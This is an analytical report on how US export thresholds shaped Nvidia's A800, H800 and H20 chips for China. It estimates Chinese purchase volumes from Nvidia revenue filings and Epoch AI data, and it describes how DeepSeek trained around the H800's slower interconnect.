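# Chinese purchases of Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20 chips as evidence of substitution under export limits

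## The export limits, the permitted chips and how substitution is measured

Since 2022 the United States has restricted the artificial intelligence (AI) chips that companies may sell to China. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for such chips, responded by designing weaker versions for Chinese customers. The A800 and H800 complied with the limit of October 2022, and the H20 complied with the tighter one of October 2023. Chinese companies bought all three. The prices they paid and the quantities they bought are some of the only direct evidence of how much demand moves to the next-best chip when a government bars the best one.

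Buyers cut off from a restricted chip can spend their money on something else, or they can spend as much or more on the weaker permitted chip because they need extra units to do the same work. Judging where the Chinese purchases fall between these extremes requires knowing which chip properties the limits covered, which they left out, and which capabilities Nvidia reduced in each chip to comply.

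### What an AI chip does

An AI chip does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying tables of numbers, which graphics processors (GPUs) do well. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the specialised units that Nvidia added to its chips in 2017. Each unit multiplied two four-by-four tables and added a third, which makes 64 multiply-and-add steps in a single tick of the chip's clock. Later versions handle bigger tables and shorter numbers. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so a chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers will typically do 600 trillion on 8-bit ones.

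Buyers pay for a chip's computing speed, its memory bandwidth (how fast it reads its own memory) and its interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips). Which of these limits performance depends on the task.

Training a model depends mainly on computing speed and interconnect (the links between chips). The developer feeds the model text in huge batches, so once a chip has fetched a weight (one of the billions of adjustable numbers that make up the model), it can use that weight on thousands of words before fetching the next. Reading memory therefore takes little time per multiplication, and computing speed limits how fast each chip can work. A large model also needs thousands of chips working together. After each batch, they have to combine their corrections to the weights before starting the next, so slow links leave them idle.

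Running a finished model depends mainly on memory bandwidth. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip reads through the weights while doing only about two operations with each. A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits apiece takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes per second, so one pass through the weights takes 17.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about half a millisecond. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022 and 2023, computes nearly seven times as fast but reads only 3.35 terabytes per second, so the same pass takes 21 milliseconds, and the H20 is about a fifth faster at this task. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, put the H20's lead over the H100 in running language models at more than 20%, though they wrote before the H20 had reached mass production.

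That calculation assumes a single user. A company serving the public answers many people at once, and each weight the chip reads is used for all of them. On the same figures, the H20's computing speed becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100's at about 295. The memory that each conversation takes up would push both numbers higher. Reading a long prompt also resembles training, since the chip can process all of its words together. So the H20 has an advantage in generating text in small batches, but not in every way of running a model.

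### October 2022: speed and interconnect together

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first published thresholds. The bureau, which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, required a licence to send advanced chips to China and said it would presume to refuse most applications. The chip thresholds took effect on 21 October 2022. They caught a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

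- It could exchange 600 gigabytes per second or more with other chips, counting traffic in both directions and leaving out its connection to memory.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the numbers it worked on, came to 4,800 or more.

Later rules named the product in the second condition total processing performance, or TPP. Multiplying by bit length makes speeds in different number formats comparable, so 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second both score 4,800. If a chip's score varies by format, the highest score counts.

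Nvidia's A100, its leading chip of 2020, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has an interconnect of 600 gigabytes per second, according to Nvidia's datasheet (2021). Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% over the speed limit, and its interconnect is exactly at the interconnect limit. The H100 is far over the speed limit, with a TPP of about 15,800, and has an interconnect of 900 gigabytes per second.

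The limits applied only to chips that met both conditions, so lowering either one was enough to avoid them, and Nvidia lowered the interconnect speed. Lenovo Press's product guide *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (2023) gives the link speed as the only difference between the A100 and the A800, with 600 gigabytes per second on the A100 and 400 on the A800. Adding the A800's ordinary 64-gigabyte-per-second connection to its server brings the total to 464, still well under the threshold. The H800 was an H100 with its interconnect cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that it was also slower in 64-bit arithmetic, which matters a good deal for scientific simulation but very little for AI.

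The 2022 rule set no limit on computing speed for chips with a slow enough interconnect. The A800's interconnect speed was a third below the threshold, but its computing speed was not below the separate threshold for speed. The H800's total processing performance (TPP) was more than three times that speed threshold. A buyer running a model that fitted on one chip lost nothing by using an A800 instead of an A100. A buyer training a large model across thousands of chips did lose some performance, and the amount depended on how well its engineers could work around the slower links.

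### October 2023: speed and density

A year later the bureau restricted the modified chips too. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that officials dropped the interconnect test because they thought these chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that test with two measures of the chip itself.

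TPP kept its old meaning under a tidier definition: twice the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, times the bit length. The doubling is there because chip makers count one multiply-and-add as two operations, so the speed on a datasheet usually needs no further adjustment. For the H20:

TPP = 148 trillion operations per second × 16 bits = 2,368

The 8-bit figure gives the same answer, 296 × 8 = 2,368.

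Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The area covers the processing silicon and leaves out the separate stacks of memory beside it. The H20 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100, and the piece of silicon in an H100 measures 814 square millimetres. On that area:

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

CSET interprets the density limit as a response to officials' worry about Chinese companies using weaker chips in larger numbers. Officials wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600, but that alone would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming cards. Newer designs and manufacturing processes pack more computing into each square millimetre, so the bureau could use density to roughly distinguish modern chips from old ones.

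For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the 2023 thresholds work as follows:

- A chip needs a full licence, which the bureau will normally refuse for China, if its TPP is 4,800 or more. It also needs one if its TPP is 1,600 or more and its density is 5.92 or more.
- A chip needs an expedited licence for China if its TPP is at least 2,400 but under 4,800 and its density at least 1.6 but under 5.92. The same goes for a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2 but under 5.92.

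The A800 and H800 failed on TPP alone. The H20 narrowly passed every test. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below the 2,400 limit, and its density of 2.9 is about 9% below the 3.2 limit. Patel and colleagues described the design as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

On a piece of silicon as large as the H100's, the density limit would have allowed a TPP of up to about 2,600, so it was the 2,400 limit that held down the H20's speed. But a chip with the H20's TPP needs more than 740 square millimetres of silicon to stay under the density limit of 3.2, so Nvidia had to sell a very large chip with most of its computing power missing rather than a small, cheap one of the same speed. This matters for substitution because it keeps up the cost of each unit of computing for Chinese buyers.

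Neither threshold in the 2023 rule covers memory, and the rule dropped the earlier test of interconnect speed, so Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100 and the full 900-gigabyte-per-second interconnect. The rule sharply limited processing power, which matters most for training, but didn't restrict memory bandwidth, which matters most for text generation.

The new thresholds took effect on 17 November 2023, but sales of the older chips stopped sooner because the US government made the licence requirement immediate for Nvidia in late October. Lenovo had withdrawn the A800 by 26 October. The H20 did not need an export licence until April 2025.

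### The chips side by side

The table lists the server-module version of each Nvidia chip, using the 80-gigabyte model for the A100 and A800. Speeds are peak figures in trillions of 16-bit operations per second.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect bandwidth | Legal sale in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s | 2020 to August 2022 |
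| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s | Late 2022 to October 2023 |
| H100 | 990 | about 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Licence needed since August 2022, before volume sales |
| H800 | 990 | about 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s | Early 2023 to October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Early 2024 to April 2025; under licence from mid-2025 |
| H200 | 990 | about 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Approved in December 2025 for licensed customers |

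In the table, "dense" means that the speed excludes the gain from a feature of Nvidia's recent chips that skips multiplications by zero. The feature works only if at least two numbers in every group of four are zero. A model that meets this condition is called "sparse", and the chip's nominal speed doubles when running it. Datasheets often print only the doubled figure, with the condition in a footnote. Both the 2022 and the 2023 rules use dense figures.

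A common error is to ignore the footnote and compare the H200's performance with sparsity to the H20's without it. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) gives the H200 thirteen times the computing performance of the H20, based on 3,958 trillion operations per second against 296. Both figures are for 8-bit numbers, but the H200 figure, which is the one Nvidia advertises, includes sparsity. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board* lists the H200 at 3,958 with sparsity and 1,979 without. When both chips are measured without sparsity, the H200 has 6.7 times the performance of the H20, and the 16-bit figures in the table give the same ratio. Its memory bandwidth is only 1.2 times the H20's.

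Even the figure of 6.7 probably overstates the difference in practice. It is based on theoretical peaks, which, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, assume a clock speed that a chip can hold only briefly before it runs too hot. The H20 also has more memory bandwidth relative to its computing speed than the H200, so it should spend less time waiting for data and come closer to its peak.

Different chips can be added up in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing speed of one H100. An H800 or an H200 counts as 1, an A800 as 0.32 and an H20 as 0.15, so a million H20s come to about 150,000 H100-equivalents. Like TPP, this unit leaves out memory, so it undervalues the H20 for anyone who bought it to generate text.

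### Two measures of substitution

"How much demand moves" can mean money or computing power, and the two can give very different answers. Spending retention is the money version:

Spending retention = money spent on the best permitted chip ÷ money buyers would have spent without the limit

Compute retention is the same comparison in computing power:

Compute retention = computing power obtained ÷ computing power buyers would have obtained without the limit

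Suppose, with invented numbers, that a barred chip costs $20,000 and supplies 10 units of computing power, while the best permitted chip costs $10,000 and supplies 2. Without the limit, buyers would have bought 100 of the barred chips, spending $2 million for 1,000 units. With the limit, they buy 160 of the permitted chips and nothing else, spending $1.6 million for 320 units. Spending retention is 80% and compute retention is 32%.

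The seller in this example has kept most of its revenue, and a look at its accounts would suggest that the limit barely worked. The buyers have lost two thirds of their computing power. What links the two figures is the price of computing. When buyers have no other source of chips:

Compute retention = spending retention × (computing power per dollar of the permitted chip ÷ computing power per dollar of the barred chip)

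In this example, the permitted chip provides 0.2 units of computing power per thousand dollars and the barred chip 0.5, a ratio of 0.4. Spending retention of 80% therefore means computing power retention of 80% × 0.4 = 32%. A price rise can widen the gap between the two measures. If the seller charged $12,500 for the permitted chip and buyers still took 160, spending retention would reach 100% with no gain in computing power.

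Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate total processing performance (TPP) per dollar from launch prices. The B300, Nvidia's fastest chip of 2025, gives 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200, so the H200 gives about twice as much as the H20. A buyer who would have bought H200s but spent the whole budget on H20s would have a spending retention of 100% and a compute retention of about 50%. If the buyer would have bought B300s instead, compute retention would be just under 20%. These ratios are rough because Nvidia seldom publishes prices for its data-centre chips, large customers negotiate their own, and prices in China may differ from those elsewhere.

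The measured gap between exportable and unrestricted chips depends on when the comparison chip was released, because thresholds set in 2023 stay fixed while the chips sold elsewhere improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that by 2025, before Washington approved the H200, the best American chip had up to 23.6 times the TPP of the best exportable one. Under such a limit, a buyer could keep its spending level and still fall further behind buyers elsewhere each year.

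The denominator of each measure is an estimate of what buyers would have bought without the limit. Nobody can observe that quantity, so any retention figure is only as reliable as the estimate.

### A ceiling on each chip and a quota on output

The American thresholds bar the sale of any chip above a stated performance but do not limit how many weaker chips a customer may buy. The United States also controlled chips bound for Chinese supercomputers, but it set no overall limit for China. According to CSET's summary of the 2023 rule, data-centre chips below the thresholds can be exported freely unless another export control applies.

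An output quota, unlike a per-chip ceiling, limits the total number of chips, or their total computing power, that companies may produce or sell. In the invented example, buyers facing a per-chip ceiling could recover all 1,000 units of computing power by buying 500 of the weaker chips for $5 million. Under a quota that fixed total computing power at 320 units, they could not get more at any price. Extra demand would raise prices instead, so spending retention could rise above 100% while compute retention stayed at 32%.

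Under a per-chip ceiling, high spending on a permitted chip is therefore a sign that buyers are at least partly working around the restriction, whereas under a quota it shows how much they would pay to escape the limit. All the Chinese purchases of the A800, H800 and H20 took place under per-chip ceilings, which did not apply to most of the world. The 2023 rule extended licensing to 43 more countries, largely to stop chips reaching China through them, but customers in the United States and most of its allies could still buy the H100.

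When factories are full, a Chinese company trying to make up for weak chips by buying more of them can face a shortage even where the law sets no maximum. TechInsights noted in December 2025 that new Chinese orders for the H200 would compete directly with existing customers' orders for limited supplies of chips and memory. In a shortage, a company's purchases reflect what Nvidia could deliver as well as what the company wanted.

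## From Nvidia's revenue reports to estimates of chips bought

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold of any one model, so outsiders have to estimate how many A800s, H800s and H20s Chinese customers bought. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of computing power for AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a calculation with three inputs:

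Chips sold = Nvidia's computing revenue × the chip's share of that revenue ÷ the chip's average price

Nvidia reports computing revenue as a line within its data-centre business. The line covers chips and the servers Nvidia sells with them. It also includes some software and cloud rental, which Epoch estimates at 1% to 5% of the total and excludes. Nvidia reports switches and cables for linking servers under a separate networking line. To calculate how many of a given chip were sold, Epoch has to estimate the chip's share of computing revenue and its price, so an error in either directly affects the result.

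### The H20

Nvidia's fiscal 2025 ended on 26 January 2025, so it covers almost exactly the H20's first year on sale. Epoch gives computing revenue for the year as $102.3 billion and the H20's share as about 13%. It assumes a 2024 price between $10,000 and $15,000, with a central figure of about $12,200 (the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two limits multiplied together). Then:

$102.3 billion × 13% = $13.3 billion of H20 revenue

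$13.3 billion ÷ $12,200 = about 1.09 million chips

At $10,000 a chip, the same revenue would mean 1.33 million chips, and at $15,000 about 890,000.

Epoch took the price range from press reports. Reuters reported $12,000 to $15,000 per card in February 2024, and the hardware site TechPowerUp reported $12,000 that July. These may be resellers' prices rather than what Nvidia received. If they include a reseller's margin, Nvidia earned less per chip and sold more chips for the same revenue than the central estimate suggests.

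Reuters also reported in February 2025 that analysts estimated Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, for more than $12 billion. That count is within 10% of the result above but doesn't strongly confirm it, because the analysts' figures imply a price of about $12,000 per chip, almost the same as Epoch's. If that price is wrong, both counts are wrong in the same direction.

The 13% share is harder to defend than the price. The first of Epoch's two reasons for it is that China supplied about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. But that is a share of everything Nvidia sells, including gaming cards. Using it as the H20's share of computing revenue means assuming that Chinese customers split their spending between computing and other products as Nvidia's customers worldwide do. Each percentage point of error in the share changes the estimate by about 84,000 chips.

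Epoch's other reason is better because it uses a reported figure instead of a guess. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter to April 2025, which was also about 13% of computing revenue. At Epoch's central price for 2025, $11,400, those sales come to about 400,000 chips, and its price range of $10,000 to $13,000 gives 350,000 to 460,000. However, this quarter came after the year in question, and the H20's share may have been different while sales were still building up.

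The quarterly data in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* add up to about 963,000 H20s in calendar 2024. This is below 1.09 million mostly because the calendar year leaves out January 2025. The total over the H20's whole time on sale is about 1.5 million, but not all of those chips went to China. Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to China-based customers in the quarter to July 2025, and about $650 million of H20 sales to a customer elsewhere. At $11,400 each, that is about 57,000 chips, which leaves about 1.44 million for China.

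### The A800 and H800

The estimates for the earlier chips, the A800 and H800, are less well supported because Nvidia has never published revenue for either one, as far as Epoch knows. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a companion dataset on who owns AI chips infers their volumes from Chinese customers' total purchases. China accounted for 19% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the relevant period, and Epoch assigns about 20% of computing revenue to the A800 and H800 together. The chip counts are the China revenue figure divided by a price, so they can't be used to check that figure. If Chinese customers bought other data-centre chips from Nvidia in the same months, the method counts those as A800s and H800s too.

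The *Financial Times* reported an A800 price of about $10,000 in 2023, and Epoch uses a range of $10,000 to $15,000, the same as for the A100. Reuters reported that a server with eight H800s sold for 2 million yuan (about $280,000), or $35,000 per chip including the rest of the server. In one cost breakdown of a comparable H100 server, the full machine costs about 38% more than its eight chips. Removing that premium leaves roughly $25,000 per H800. Epoch's range for the H800 is $25,000 to $35,000. It disregards the highest "street" price, $69,000, as almost certainly unrepresentative.

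The chips' time on sale doesn't match Nvidia's fiscal years, so the calculation is easier to follow backwards, from chips to revenue. Epoch's quarterly data add up to about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. At the central prices of $12,200 and $29,600, these would have cost about $1.5 billion and $3.4 billion, or $4.9 billion together. If that was 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue over the period, the total was about $25 billion. This is plausible for the year to October 2023, since Epoch lists $11.3 billion for fiscal 2023 and $38.9 billion for fiscal 2024. Applying 20% to the whole of fiscal 2024 would give $7.8 billion, which is too high because sales of both chips stopped about three months before that year ended.

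If revenue is held fixed and only the prices vary, the estimates range from 98,000 to 148,000 A800s and from 98,000 to 138,000 H800s. The split of revenue between the two chips is also uncertain. Chinese customers would have received about 166,000 chips if they had spent all $4.9 billion on H800s, and about 400,000 if they had spent it all on A800s. The total computing power varies much less, because the H800 costs more than twice as much as the A800 and computes about three times as fast. Buying only H800s would have provided about 166,000 H100-equivalents, buying only A800s about 130,000, and Epoch's own mix about 155,000. For the A800 and H800, the estimate of computing power is therefore more reliable than the estimate of the number of chips.

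### Epoch's totals and the check against Nvidia's own count

| Chip | Quarters with sales | Estimated chips | Price range | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Q4 2022 to Q4 2023 | 121,000 | $10,000–15,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | Q1 2023 to Q4 2023 | 116,000 | $25,000–35,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | Q1 2024 to Q3 2025 | 1,495,000 | $10,000–15,000 in 2024; $10,000–13,000 in 2025 | 224,000 |

On these figures, 116,000 H800s provided about half as much computing speed as nearly 1.5 million H20s, so comparing the two periods by chip counts alone would be badly misleading. For a baseline from before the controls, Epoch thinks Chinese customers probably bought 10% to 20% of Nvidia's A100s. Its data show about 589,000 A100s sold worldwide in the first nine months of 2022, so the Chinese share would be 59,000 to 118,000.

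Epoch gives a 90% interval for each quarterly estimate. For the H20 in the last quarter of 2024, it estimates 325,000 chips, with an interval of 251,000 to 424,000. The top of the interval is 1.7 times the bottom, and the price range alone accounts for a factor of 1.5. The interval therefore seems to reflect mostly uncertainty about price, and the true number could fall outside it if the revenue share is badly wrong.

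Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* expresses more confidence in its estimates for Nvidia than for any other company, partly because Nvidia has disclosed some totals. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper-generation chips for $100 billion. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million, but Epoch adjusted the model to get this close, so the match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would otherwise be. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the researchers found in January 2026 that their code was using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than they had intended. Correcting this raised the estimated number of H100s and H200s above what Nvidia had apparently disclosed, so they increased their price assumptions a little, which brought the total almost back to its previous level.

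Huang's count also excluded China, so it supports the general method but does not directly check the estimates for the H800 or the H20. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does not provide a check either. Its totals for the A800 and H800 match Epoch's to the last digit, so they are almost certainly the same estimate.

### Two figures for revenue from China

Nvidia's revenue from China in fiscal 2025 was either $17.1 billion or $25.0 billion, depending on how sales are assigned to countries. Nvidia used the customer's billing location until the middle of fiscal 2026, when it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters. In its report for the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia explained that the billing location was often just where a customer centralised its invoices, and that the products almost always went somewhere else.

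The effect could be large. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion of Nvidia's fiscal 2025 revenue, yet shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of the company's total revenue. Nvidia's older basis assigned purchases by a Chinese company that paid through a Singapore office to Singapore, while the newer one assigns them to China.

The newer series comes from the annual report for fiscal 2026, in which Nvidia restated the two previous years but not fiscal 2023. The last row adds the half-year figure from Nvidia (2026). Both series include Hong Kong.

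| Fiscal year | China by billing location | Share of Nvidia's revenue | China by customer headquarters | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% | not available | |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | not available | | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| 2027, first half | not available | | $12.4 billion | 7% |

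The choice of series changes the trend as well as the level. Between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, the first year of the H20, Nvidia's total revenue grew by 114%. Its revenue from China grew by 66% in the older series, which is based on billing location, and doubled in the newer one, which is based on customers' headquarters. Because China nearly kept pace with total revenue in the newer series, someone who used it to measure spending retention would conclude that the tighter limit of 2023 had cost Nvidia very little.

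That conclusion holds only if the extra $7.9 billion was spent on permitted chips in China, and the evidence suggests it wasn't. In the quarter to April 2025, customers headquartered in China accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but the H20 made up only about 13% of computing revenue. If Epoch had used the newer series to calculate the H20's share for fiscal 2025, it would have estimated about 1.6 million chips for that year alone, more than its figure for the H20's entire time on sale.

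The headquarters figure can also miss chips that went to China, because Nvidia assigns revenue by the headquarters of its direct customer, often a manufacturer that builds the chips into servers. If a Taiwanese manufacturer bought H20s and sold the finished servers to a company in Beijing, the revenue would appear under Taiwan. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers came from end customers in the United States and Europe, but it doesn't say where the other 24% came from.

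### What else the China total contains

Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, provides figures for estimating how much of the China total came from products other than the H20. In the quarter to April 2025, customers headquartered in China accounted for $9.7 billion of revenue. Hopper data-centre shipments to China, which at that point meant the H20, came to $4.6 billion. That leaves about $5.1 billion from other products, or more if some of the H20s passed through Taiwanese manufacturers. A year later, Nvidia shipped no Hopper data-centre chips to China, but customers headquartered there still accounted for $4.55 billion of revenue.

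The remainder probably includes gaming cards and chips for workstations and cars. Chinese resellers and computer makers may also buy products that end up with users in other countries, and Chinese companies can buy equipment for data centres they run abroad. Nvidia's filings don't break down the China total by product or place of use, so nobody can assign an amount to each of these.

In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia's worldwide revenue from everything outside its data-centre business was $4.95 billion. Even if customers headquartered in China had bought every gaming card, workstation chip and car chip Nvidia sold, the $5.1 billion remainder would still have included some data-centre products. They must have bought only part of that output, so the data-centre portion was probably well over a billion dollars. It could have been networking equipment, or stronger chips for use outside China.

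The unexplained amount has since grown. Revenue from customers headquartered in China fell to between $3 billion and $4 billion a quarter for the rest of fiscal 2026, then reached $7.9 billion in the quarter to July 2026, again exceeding Nvidia's worldwide revenue outside data centres ($7.2 billion). A lasting return of permitted chips is unlikely to explain the rise, because in its outlook that August Nvidia assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in the following quarter.

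The China total is therefore at best a loose upper limit on spending on the permitted chip. Epoch estimates H20 spending at $13.3 billion, which would be 78% of the fiscal 2025 total on the older basis and 53% on the newer.

### How much weight each source can bear

Nvidia's filings are the strongest evidence, because the company is legally responsible for them and outside auditors check the annual ones. When Nvidia gives a dollar figure for a named chip, as with the $4.6 billion of H20 sales, that figure should override any estimate. But the filings contain no chip prices and few unit counts, and the change of definition added $7.9 billion to the China figure for fiscal 2025 without any additional sales.

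Executives' public statements sometimes include unit counts that the filings lack, but the figures tend to be round and may not count whole chips. When Huang gave a total of 6 million for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so the number of chips was 3 million.

Analysts' estimates are weaker evidence. They can be well informed, and Epoch at least publishes its assumptions and code. But different analysts often start from the same few reported prices, so several similar estimates may be little better evidence than one.

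Press reports of orders are the weakest evidence of how many chips buyers received. The reported figures can be inconsistent. For example, the *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that the cloud company Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips, but Epoch's prices suggest that many chips would cost about $20 billion. More importantly, ordered chips may never be delivered, because a customer can cancel, Nvidia can run short of supply, or a government can block the shipment, as the US government did with the H20 in April 2025. Orders still indicate what buyers wanted at the time.

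Nvidia records revenue only when it delivers, so its sales figures avoid this problem. But it often delivers to a server manufacturer, and the chips can take weeks or months more to start running in a data centre.

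## August 2022 to October 2023: the A800 and H800

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. The requirement took effect immediately, according to a company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. The published thresholds took effect about eight weeks later. Converge Digest reported that the letter also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia could still sell a chip that fell short on either measure, so it knew what a permitted replacement would look like before the government published the rule.

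Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to October 2022 included about $400 million of Chinese sales that the letter put in doubt. Fortune (2022) reported this as the amount Nvidia could lose. But *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (Ye, Kirton and Lin, 2023) noted that Nvidia had said it might lose those sales if Chinese companies decided not to buy its alternative products. The $400 million, about a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter, was therefore the loss to expect if Chinese companies bought none of these alternatives.

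Nvidia confirmed to Reuters on 7 November 2022, about ten weeks after the August restrictions, that it was offering the A800 as a replacement for the A100. Reuters had found at least two large Chinese server makers advertising the new chip, one of them in a product that had previously used the A100. Nvidia said the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter (Lee, 2022, *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*).

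The first evidence of substitution came nine days later, in Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2022). Colette Kress, the company's finance chief, told investors that sales of alternative products in China had "largely offset" the effect of the restrictions on the quarter's revenue. She didn't name the products, and since the quarter ended in October, they may have included older or weaker chips as well as the first A800s.

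Kress also described Chinese demand as soft. Nvidia took a $702 million inventory charge that quarter, mostly because it expected to sell less to Chinese data centres, and a good part of the charge was for A100s. So in late 2022, Chinese customers were switching to permitted products while their overall demand was weak. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the call, and the surge in AI spending that followed makes the 2023 figures much harder to interpret.

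### What the slower links cost

Nvidia announced the H800 in March 2023. Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* lists Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies, as users. Nvidia wouldn't describe how the chip differed from the H100, but a Chinese industry source told Reuters that Nvidia had mainly cut the chip-to-chip transfer rate to about half the H100's.

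Press reports give different transfer rates for the A800. In August 2023 the trade publication Data Center Dynamics wrote that Nvidia had halved the rate to 300 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's datasheet for a workstation version of the A800 gives 400, counting both directions, and Lenovo's guide gives the same figure for the data-centre versions. The 300 figure probably comes from a mix-up with the H800. In March of that year Data Center Dynamics had correctly given 400 for the A800, but put the H800, whose actual rate is also 400, at "around 300", which is half the A100's rate rather than half the H100's.

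The limit on link speed stayed fixed while chips improved, so the newer chip lost a larger share of its speed. The A800 kept two thirds of the A100's link speed, while the H800 kept 44% of the H100's. The H800 also computes much faster than the A800, so it is more likely to have to wait for data. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* (2023), Nvidia acknowledged the trend, describing the rules as requiring products with "an expanding gap between the two markets".

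The reduced links, which Nvidia calls NVLink, connect the chips inside a server, typically eight of them. A separate network connects the servers, so the H800's NVLink cut did not slow traffic between them. That network is the slower path even with the H800. A common network card carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, and with one card per chip, the H100's NVLink is nine times as fast as the network and the H800's is four times as fast. The cut mattered most for methods that exchange a lot of data inside each server.

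How much longer a training run takes depends on how much of its time goes on those exchanges. Suppose that an H100 spends 16% of each training step waiting for data over NVLink. On an H800 that part takes 900 ÷ 400 = 2.25 times as long and the rest is unchanged:

Time on H800 = 84% + (16% × 2.25) = 120% of the time on H100

The run takes 20% longer. If an A100 spends the same 16% of its time waiting, switching to the A800 adds only 8%. Industry experts told Reuters that the H800 would probably take 10% to 30% longer on some AI tasks and could double some costs. By the same arithmetic, a run would take 10% to 30% longer if the H100 spent 8% to 24% of its time waiting on NVLink, which is plausible for a large training run. The time would double only if the H100 spent 80% of its time waiting, so the estimate of doubled costs must describe unusual workloads or include other costs.

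Chinese companies also compared the H800 with the chips they already had. In April 2023, Tencent estimated that H800 systems would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four. An unrestricted H100 might have been faster still, but for Tencent the gain from a newer generation of chip easily outweighed the loss from slower links between chips.

### How DeepSeek trained around the cut

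The calculation above assumes that chips stop computing while they exchange data. If engineers can overlap the two, slower links don't lengthen training unless the exchanges take longer than the computing. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used this overlap on the 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3, a language model it released in December 2024.

DeepSeek-V3 needs a lot of communication between chips (DeepSeek, 2024). It is a "mixture of experts", meaning that much of it consists of many smaller networks, the experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token, which greatly reduces the computing. Because the experts are on different chips, the system has to keep sending tokens to the right chips and collecting the results.

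DeepSeek used several methods to keep this traffic from slowing the run:

- A scheduling method called DualPipe splits the work into small batches and sends the data for one while the chips compute on another.
- Custom communication software makes full use of both NVLink and the network between servers.
- Careful use of memory let DeepSeek avoid tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits single multiplications across several chips and makes them exchange partial results at every layer of the model.
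- Much of the arithmetic uses 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which also halves the space they take, so there is less to store and send.

Avoiding tensor parallelism was the most direct response to the H800's weakness, because tensor parallelism depends heavily on fast links inside a server. DualPipe mainly dealt with traffic between servers, which would have been a problem on H100s too, so the export limit does not explain all of this engineering.

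DeepSeek reported that the overlap brought the cost of exchanging tokens between experts close to zero. Its published figures make it possible to check how busy the chips were. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put the training cost at about 250 billion operations per token. The main training run processed 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million chip-hours:

250 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations

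3.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.664 million × 3,600 seconds) = about 386 trillion operations per second per chip

That is 39% of the H800's 16-bit peak and half that share of its 8-bit peak. Large training runs on unrestricted chips also fall far short of peak speed, so slow links can't explain most of the shortfall. DeepSeek did not publish a matching run on H100s, which would be the only direct measure of how much performance it lost to the cut.

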